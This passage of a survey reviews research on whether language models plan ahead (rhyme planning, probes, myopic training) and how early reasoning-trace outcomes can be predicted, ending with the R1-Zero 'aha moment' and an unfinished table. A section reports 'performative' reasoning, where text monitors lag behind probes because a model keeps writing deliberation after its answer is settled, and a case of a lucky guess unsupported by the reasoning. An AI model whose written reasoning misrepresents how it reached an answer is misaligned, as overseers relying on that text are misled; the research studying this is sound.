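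Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later tested the same couplet on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the newline.

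The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can contain invented details, so the changed endings are better evidence than the descriptions.

### When the last word stops being a surprise

Suppose a reader who has seen only the first line gives "rabbit" a 1 in 32 chance of ending the second, which is a surprisal of 5 bits. An observer who finds the features for "rabbit" and "habit" equally active at the newline might give each a probability of one half, which reduces the surprisal of "rabbit" to 1 bit. The reader's surprisal may also fall to 1 bit, but only after reading "His hunger was like a starving". The next-token distribution at the newline helps neither of them much, because it covers only the first word of the second line, "His".

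The model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information beyond it, but they save an ordinary observer much of the work of finding a suitable word. Resampling the line many times would also show which endings are likely, and Lindsey and colleagues drew 500 samples per experiment to do this. But resampling alone cannot show that the model represented the last word first and that the rest of the line depended on it.

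Activations reveal later words better in some texts than in others. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on open models to predict a word that the model had yet to write. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the newline on average, and probes at the newline predicted it far better. They also did better than probes placed one token later, even though the model had processed more of the line by then. In the Gemma 3 models, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

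A rhyme is also easy to plan. The first line sets the sound to aim for, and a rhyming dictionary lists nearly every word that would fit. Even if a reader thought "rabbit" unlikely, choosing it is only a small leap, because the sound it had to match was already known. Someone looking for a new proof has no such list and may not recognise the right idea on seeing it.

### Plans and breadcrumbs

A model can hold information about a later word without having planned ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

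They tested the two by changing how training assigns credit. Let $\ell_j$ be the error in predicting the token at position $j$, and treat the parameters $\theta$ as if each position $i$ had its own copy, $\theta_i$. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters according to

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j>i$ reward calculations at one position for reducing errors at later ones. "Myopic" training omits these terms, so it rewards only calculations that help immediately. The difference in performance between the two kinds of training indicates how much pre-caching helps.

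Computing ahead for later tokens helped a great deal in an artificial task. The model read a series of random numbers and sometimes had to give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten. This is much easier if the model has already computed each sine when its number appeared. The error was below 0.1 with ordinary training and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

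On ordinary text, myopic training did only slightly worse than normal training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss (its average prediction error) of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

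A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Probes that predicted up to five tokens ahead relied more on features that helped predict the next token than on pre-cached features.

These results are compatible with the rhyme experiment. They are averages over ordinary text, in which few words need as much preparation as a rhyme. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), a model's computations reached only a few tokens ahead when it generated strings from a formal grammar, but further when it had to find a path. The two explanations also concern why training produced a feature, whereas the interventions on Haiku show what the feature does. Training could have produced a "rabbit" feature partly because it helps to choose "like" in the middle of the line, and the feature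 would still control how the line ends.

### Planning in smaller models

Haiku's parameters are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a strict test for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. An early feature counts as part of a plan only if it represents a particular later word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes the words in between and removes the later word from the output. They gave the "grab it" line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" as the next line. None of its features passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the model combined cues from the sound of "grab it" and the meaning of "had to".

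The same model did plan when writing some short programs. To sort a list of pairs by their second element, it had to write a comma after the list's name and the index 1 eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed an early feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Gemma could switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next, so asking whether a model plans in general makes little sense.

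In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In what they call forward planning, an early representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Their simplest task requires planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Multiplying the planned-word features by five corrected many of the failures in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have had the mechanism but used it too weakly.

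Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. It mostly looked up the rhyme near the end of the second line, where features that detect the end of a line of verse made it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases. The middle of the second line changed too, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original wording had. They count this as forward planning with little backward planning.

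Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on first lines with one rhyme and on first lines with another, then added that difference at a single token. This changed a line by a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words before a rhyme already made it more likely, they removed the first line and the rhyming word and had the model complete what remained. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues describe this planning as universal, though weaker in small models.

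The two studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Maar and colleagues test whether the middle of a line points to its rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a rewritten middle points to the new rhyme better than the original middle does, while the model is still under pressure to produce that rhyme. That pressure may hide a weak effect. Where the researchers intervene also matters. Most of the models Maar and colleagues tested responded only to changes at the last word of the first line. Changing how a model represents that word is close to changing the prompt, so a new rhyme alone does not show that the model had chosen an ending in advance, and the changes in the middle of the next line are better evidence.

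### Readable but unused

The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound to rhyme with. Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of lines took the new rhyme. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched rhymes, although probes could predict the rhyme from their newline activations. These models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. A probe can therefore predict a word from information that the model does not use, and the same may be true of probes that predict whether an answer will be right.

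Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the units within attention layers that copy information between positions. These heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline.

In much smaller models, even strong interventions at the newline do not change the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a feature for a rhyme word such as "around" at the newline, Gemma 2 2B began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out.", which still rhymes with "about" in the line before.

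This could have been because the features were the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced the newline's entire state with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation.

The finding also changes how to interpret an apparent replication. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin reported that interventions on two small models worked at a single position, as they had in Haiku. According to a July 2026 correction, this position was the last token before the rhyme, not the newline. Adding a feature there can change the next word directly, without any plan.

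### Why larger models might plan more

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the word it plans to write and also learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. Choosing "an" before "accountant", for example, has little in common with writing a line that ends in "rabbit". A small model may do better by using its limited capacity for simpler patterns that improve more of its predictions.

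They also point to the weakness in next-token learning that the path-star experiments exposed. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", the text still supplies "an" for the next prediction. A model that trains on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from the "a" it wrote, so failing to plan hurts its results more.

This idea fits the comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in the tuned versions. In the programming tasks, the untuned Gemma-2-2B did as well as the tuned one where improvisation was enough but worse where the solution needed a plan. The untuned model still showed some planning, so tuning seems to have strengthened an ability that next-token learning had already begun to produce. But instruction tuning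 can combine several training methods, and neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

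## How early the outcome of a reasoning trace can be predicted

When a model picks a rhyme before writing a line, an observer can often predict the line's ending from the model's activations. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, with no rhyme to constrain how it ends. If the solution depends on an unexpected idea, its success should be hard to predict until that idea appears. Researchers have tested this by resampling a trace from many points to see how often it ends in a correct answer, and by training probes to predict the result from the model's activations.

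### Measuring a leap by resampling

The method starts with one finished reasoning trace. A researcher cuts it off at a series of points, has the same model continue from each point many times, and counts how many continuations reach the correct answer. If $c$ is the text up to a cut, this share estimates the success probability

$$V(c)=\Pr(\text{the final answer is correct}\mid c)$$

In a plot of $V$ against position, a leap appears as a sudden rise. An estimate of $V$ from $N$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$. At $V=0.5$ this is 5 percentage points for 100 continuations and 12.5 for 16. Precise estimates take a lot of computation, since 128 continuations from each of 20 points in a 4,000-token trace total about 5 million tokens.

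The curve measures something different from the surprisal of a token. Take the earlier example of a model that might treat a problem about whole numbers as one about points on a curve. Suppose it solves the problem 60 percent of the time with this idea and 1 percent of the time without it. If the idea can enter at only one place, where the token "Geometrically" has a probability of 1/64, the success probability just before that token is

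$$\tfrac{1}{64}\times 0.6+\tfrac{63}{64}\times 0.01\approx 0.02$$

and drawing the token raises it to 0.6. But if the idea has thirty places to enter, about 38 percent of runs will contain it, and the success probability is already 0.23 at the start. The same token, with the same surprisal of 6 bits, is now a much smaller leap, because the model would probably have had other chances to find the idea.

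### Why large jumps cannot be the rule

Every continuation from $c$ begins with some token $x$. The success probability at $c$ must therefore equal the average of the success probabilities one token later, weighted by how likely the model is to draw each token:

$$V(c)=\sum_x p(x\mid c)\,V(c,x)$$

So the expected next value equals the present value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. If $V$ is 0.1, the next token might raise it to 0.55 with probability 1/10 and lower it to 0.05 with probability 9/10, because these average to 0.1. $V$ can't be likely to rise far. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) explain in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that an exact forecast of the final result already allows for everything further reasoning is expected to do, so nobody can predict which way its next revision will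 go.

This limits how often a trace with poor prospects can turn into one that is nearly sure to succeed. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and let $r$ be the share of traces whose success probability ever reaches 0.9. Stop each of these traces at the first point where it does. At least 90 percent of them will go on to succeed, and they cannot outnumber all the successes, so

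$$0.9\,r\le 0.1,\qquad r\le \tfrac{1}{9}$$

At most one trace in nine can reach 0.9, whether in one jump or gradually. With a starting point of 0.6, the limit would be two in three. Sudden jumps to near-certain success are therefore possible on any problem, but they can happen in most traces only if the model was already likely to succeed.

A single step obeys a similar limit. If a step has probability $p$ and raises the success probability from $V$ to $V'$, then $pV'\le V$, and in bits

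$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{V'}{V}$$

Resampling detects leaps relative to the model's own predictions. A step that raises the probability of success from 0.1 to 0.9 must have a surprisal of at least 3.2 bits under the model's distribution. A reader's surprisal has no such connection to the success curve. If a model nearly always finds a certain trick, the curve will stay flat when the trick appears, even if no reader would have thought of it.

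Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, prove a related result about the total movement of the curve. If $V_0$ is the success probability at the start and $V_d$ its value after step $d$, then

$$\sum_d \mathbb{E}\big[(V_{d+1}-V_d)^2\big]=V_0(1-V_0)$$

For a problem that the model solves 10 percent of the time, the squared changes in its success probability over a trace sum to 0.09 on average. A jump of 40 percentage points in either direction adds 0.16 to this sum, so traces contain at most 0.56 such jumps on average. Once the success probability gets close to 0 or 1, later steps can change it only slightly on average.

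These limits apply only if the model samples the trace itself, with the same settings as the continuations. They fail once someone selects among the samples. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sampled several candidate passages, kept the one with the highest success probability, and repeated the process from there. The success probability rose almost steadily. The extra information came from the known correct answer, which the researchers used to score every candidate.

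### Forking tokens

In their 2024 paper *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for single tokens that decide an answer. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven tasks, always choosing the most probable token. At each position they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten, and drew 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per question. They then used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers.

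The test found at least one such change in 63 percent of questions that asked for the last letters of four names, 43 percent of general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark and 27 percent of grade-school word problems. It found none in questions about flipping a coin. One question asked the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer among the continuations until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia", the first name of another actress. Nearly all continuations then gave the wrong answer, but the outcome would have been different if the model had written "Robin" at that position. Other forks were at tokens that seem unimportant. In a word problem about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or "by".

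The results show how much can depend on which token is sampled, but they don't follow the martingale rule, because a path of most probable tokens is not a typical sample. If "Mia" is only slightly more probable than "Robin", sampling will often choose "Robin", while the path Bigelow and colleagues studied never does. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may decide what to say as they go, unlike people, who usually have some plan before speaking. The traced rhyme is evidence that this is not true in general, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models and lacked their training in long reasoning.

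Looking for forks by measuring entropy takes less compute than resampling. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) attributes effective reinforcement learning for reasoning to a minority of tokens with high entropy. This makes sense if training mainly has to change what a model does at its decision points, rather than how it completes the words and formulas in between.

A model can be uncertain about its next token even when the outcome is nearly settled, because different phrasings can lead to the same answer. Yang and colleagues report that entropy stays high while models write redundant checks of an answer, even when the probability of success is already close to 1. Their training method therefore explores alternatives at points where resampled continuations reach different outcomes. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 2.1 points higher on five benchmarks than TreeRL, which branches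 at high-entropy tokens. Their method also assigns credit differently and rewards shorter endings, so the choice of branching points may account for only part of the gain.

### Thought anchors

A single token is often too small to express an idea. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) instead resampled at the start of every sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and chose ten hard mathematics questions that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each question, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

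If resampling produces a sentence that means the same as the original, the comparison reveals little about whether the original mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They defined the importance of a sentence as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid\text{different sentence})\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{original sentence})\,\big]$$

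where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Sentences with unusually high importance are "thought anchors". They were typically sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but mattered less by this measure. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but if the plan has already made it inevitable, the model will carry it out in nearly every continuation.

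One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The success probability fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model continued with this mistake, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The model had not yet found the answer, and it reached the decimal value, 419,430, only some twenty sentences later. An observer with the resampling curve could have predicted success well before then.

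The rise also shows that a leap can be modest. Converting to decimal is a standard method that any reader with some mathematics could suggest, and it helped mainly because the model had gone wrong. The main analysis covers only twenty traces from one model, and a second measure, based on attention, agrees with it weakly. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to influence later ones more, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22.

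### Insights, tangents and guesses

Bachmann and colleagues measured how common sudden changes are on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers. They divided each trace into 20 parts and used 128 continuations to estimate the success probability at each part. An "insight" was a rise of at least 40 percentage points from one part to the next, excluding the end of the trace, and a "tangent" was a total fall of at least 30 points. A trace had a "late spike" if its success probability was still below 5 percent at the second-to-last point. It was "monotone" if its success probability never fell by more than 10 points in one step. The table gives the share of correct traces with each feature.

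| Model | Insight | Monotone | Tangent | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 42% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 15% | 33% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 17% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

These figures leave out all traces that ended in a wrong answer and all questions that a model always solved, so they do not contradict the martingale argument. In every correct trace, the success probability must rise from its starting value to 1, so large rises are common. On a question with a 10 percent success rate, at most a quarter of all traces can contain an insight, because an insight takes the success probability to at least 0.4. If 62 percent of the correct traces contain one, they make up only 6 percent of all traces, not counting any failed traces in which the probability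 rose and then fell back. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems where the curves start higher and have less room to jump, between 19 and 30 percent of correct traces contained an insight.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the success probability rises on average over correct traces, although individual curves often fall. Some of these falls are sampling error. If the true probability stayed at 0.5, two successive estimates would still show a drop of more than 10 points about 5 percent of the time. A rise of 40 points is far too large to be sampling error.

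Some of the rises match what a person would call an insight. In a geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B's success probability rose when the model inferred that two sides of a box had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. But it then jumped at a simple piece of arithmetic that the model often got wrong. In a problem about a woman's walk to a coffee shop, the success probability changed little while a model set up and solved most of a system of equations, and rose most when the model substituted the result into an equation it already had. The success probability reflects what is hard for the model, which can differ greatly from what is hard or clever for a person.

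Late spikes are usually lucky guesses. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B generated a long, unsuccessful argument and then gave the correct answer, 80, with a note that its reasoning didn't support the number. Such a guess meets both conditions for a leap because it is improbable and makes a correct answer much more likely. This is a weakness of judging results only by the final answer. A verifier that also checked the argument would reject the guess.

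Traces vary too much for a general rule about when the outcome becomes clear. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, resampled continuations from points along the traces of sixteen open models, using three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. They tracked the probability of each answer because entropy alone can miss a reversal. Entropy is the same whether two answers have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent or 30 and 70. They considered a trace committed once one answer had at least 80 percent of the continuations and stayed at or above that share to the end. Within the same model and task, the point of commitment had a standard deviation of about a third of a trace's length, twice the variation between models. Instruction-tuned models committed earlier on average, and a higher temperature delayed commitment.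 The estimates are noisy because there were only 16 continuations per point, and they may not apply to much longer reasoning because the traces had at most 600 tokens.

### A forced answer is a different measure

A researcher can interrupt the model and force it to answer immediately. This takes less compute than resampling, but unlike the success probability, it measures how good the current answer is rather than how good the final answer will be. In the problem about binary digits, forced answers did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model had a better plan but had not yet carried it out.

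Zhou and colleagues show how much the two measures can differ. At 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence saying that the answer was wrong and giving a false one. The model was correct 32 percent of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94 percent of the time when allowed to continue, about as often as without the false hint. An observer who relied on forced answers would have predicted failure in most of these cases.

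Without a misleading hint, the same model usually kept a correct answer once it had reached one. Across the 379 places where it first reached a correct answer, further reasoning reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. In 348 of those places, all four fresh continuations kept the answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems, so knowing which problem the model was working on helped to predict whether it would abandon a correct answer.

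The length of a trace is another predictor, because a long trace is a sign of a hard problem. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy when forced to answer was 8.3 points lower among traces still running at 4,096 tokens than among those still running at 2,048. Easy problems had finished early and correctly, which left the hard ones. The extra reasoning helped in this experiment. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same traces over time, the model's accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points.

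### Reading the answer from activations

Once trained, probes take less computation than resampling because they use only activations that the model computes anyway. Some predict which answer the model will give, and others predict whether it will be correct. These tasks differ because a model can settle early on a wrong answer. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that, even before a chain of thought is complete, the model's internal representations contain information about whether it will reach the correct answer.

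Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to multiple-choice questions. A probe using the activations at a single token did little better than chance, but one combining information from all tokens so far worked well. The researchers compared this probe with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model that read the partial trace and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached.

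On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor was. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability of over 90 percent as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative".

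On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the trace grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves differed by only 0.012 on average, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS, the differences were closer, at 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU, so some of its answers to hard questions may also have been predictable before they were evident in the text.

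Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the design. To keep the monitor from solving the question itself, the researchers told it to abstain if the text had not yet pointed to an answer. This meant it had to be inaccurate at the start, even when anyone who knew the subject could have guessed the model's answer. The gap shows that the written reasoning had not yet revealed the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was hard to predict from the question.

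Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work through the steps of a question that a large model can answer from memory.

Even on hard questions, much of the text can come after the answer is settled. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 80 percent confidence on GPQA-Diamond kept 97 percent of the original accuracy and saved half the tokens. On MMLU, a threshold of 95 percent kept the same share of accuracy and saved 68 percent of the tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly found that gpt-oss-20b's intermediate guesses on MATH-500 varied until a certain point in the trace, after which nearly all of them matched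 the final answer. Many of the early guesses recurred when the model attempted the same problem again, so they were partly predictable too.

The experiment on stronger and weaker models gives better evidence that the text itself can help a model solve a problem. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening part of traces by Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025 problems and let it finish them. The first 20 percent was enough to clearly improve its performance, including on problems it had previously failed to solve. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from another company and has a different writing style, also helped. The small model had no access to the large models' activations, so the help must have come from the text.

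### What a successful probe does not prove

Activations add no information to the text, so no probe can give a better forecast than the success probability unless it also has the random seed. For example, if a model solves a question in exactly half of its attempts, no probe can predict at the start which attempts will succeed.

A probe can predict correctness accurately across a whole benchmark without detecting why one attempt at a question succeeds and another fails. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 5 percent chance of solving each question in the other half. A probe that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones will predict correctness 95 percent of the time before the model has written a word. Comparing several traces of the same question is a more informative test for leaps, because difficulty cannot explain the differences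 between them.

A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information, as Ma and Rui's experiments on rhyme showed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between an answer being available early and the model having settled on it, in this case for written-out calculations. When forced to answer immediately after reading the prompt, models were often right, but their forced answers became less accurate as the reasoning went on. These answers usually became consistently correct only near the end.

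To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the component of the activations associated with the answer token. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23 percent of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, and in up to 55 percent for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. The component affects the output, but the model may need it only to write the answer token, so the experiment does not establish that the model had chosen the answer earlier and reasoned towards it.

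## The "aha moment" in reasoning models

Probes can often predict a model's answer before the model writes it, but in some traces the model seems to change its mind. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one trained only to predict text. The reward depended on the correctness of the final answer and on whether the output followed a simple format. The prompt asked the model to reason before answering but deliberately did not ask it to check or reconsider its work. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent and its traces grew much longer.

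Partway through training, the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of this equation, for $a>1$:

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

While solving an equation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero squared both sides twice and reached $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek took this to show that the model had learned to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach, which nobody had taught it to do. The researchers called the passage an aha moment for themselves too.

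The passage contains no new idea, however. After the announcement, the model squares both sides again, as it did before, and the printed text breaks off without an answer. What would help here is to treat the equation as a quadratic in $a$ instead of a quartic in $x$. It then factors as

$$(x^2+x+1-a)(x^2-x-a)=0$$

and the only solution that fits the original equation is $x=(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. That step would be a leap if a stated predictor thought it unlikely, because it nearly finishes the problem. Writing "aha" does not.

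### Where the wording comes from

R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote phrases like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found them in the model's responses to 500 mathematics problems. One response, to a question about Pascal's triangle, included "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

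Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer traces indicate better reasoning. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length. A 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets half the penalty per token of an equally wrong 500-token answer, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. This could partly explain why traces grew longer during training.

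Other work also found reflection before reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters sometimes reflected unprompted, though much less often than a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a partly trained OLMo-2 model corrected a mistake in a coding task after the researchers added "Wait," to its faulty reasoning. A model can also learn complex self-correction without ever announcing an aha moment, as happened in an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training described in *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025).

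*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough history of the word "wait". It examines 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote the word. Median accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 percent, and it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, however, 13 started using the word.

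Reinforcement learning can make a model write "wait" much more often once it has the habit. OLMo-3 started using the word in a late stage of pretraining that included reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then raised its rate from about 5 to 13 per thousand tokens. At the higher rate, "wait" appears about once every 80 tokens, so it is poor evidence of a sudden insight. R1-Zero probably followed the same course, since its base model already used the word.

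Expressions like "wait" do carry some information about errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar expression within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model was better at distinguishing faulty solutions from correct ones. It also became more likely to write such words overall, even when nothing was wrong.

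### A definition with three conditions

To test whether changes of course help, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed models through training and saved a version, or checkpoint, every 50 steps. They borrowed the psychologists' definition of insight as an abrupt restructuring of a problem, as when Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach bananas. They count an aha moment for a problem at checkpoint $k$ if three conditions hold:

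1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's chance of solving the problem was below a threshold $\delta_1$.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the chance that a trace contained a reasoning shift was below $\delta_2$.
3. At checkpoint $k$, traces with a shift do better than the average trace:

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid\text{shift})-P_k(\text{correct})>\delta_3$$

A reasoning shift requires both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a real change, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier claim.

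The definition describes a stage in a model's training, so it cannot be applied to a single trace like R1-Zero's. It is also strict, because one lucky success at any earlier checkpoint rules a problem out. Each threshold defaults to 1/8, and the researchers sampled eight attempts per problem at each checkpoint.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The tests were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They tested only the smallest model on all three. Sampling at four temperatures from 10 to 20 checkpoints per model produced slightly more than a million traces.

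A program searched the traces for cue words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning had really shifted. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.73 between GPT-4o's judgments under five wordings of its instructions, and was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators' majority judgment. But the comparison with people used only 20 traces, and the annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.42. Kou and colleagues found that AI judges' labels can even show the opposite trend from human labels, so small differences in shift rates mean little.

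### Shifts are rare and usually go with failure

About 6.3 percent of all traces contained a shift. For the smallest model, 2.6 percent of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4 percent of other traces. This comparison is misleading because it mixes the three kinds of problem. About 83 percent of that model's shifts occurred on Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift.

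The results for mathematics are more informative. The last column of the table gives the difference estimated by a regression that adjusts for which problem the model was attempting.

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
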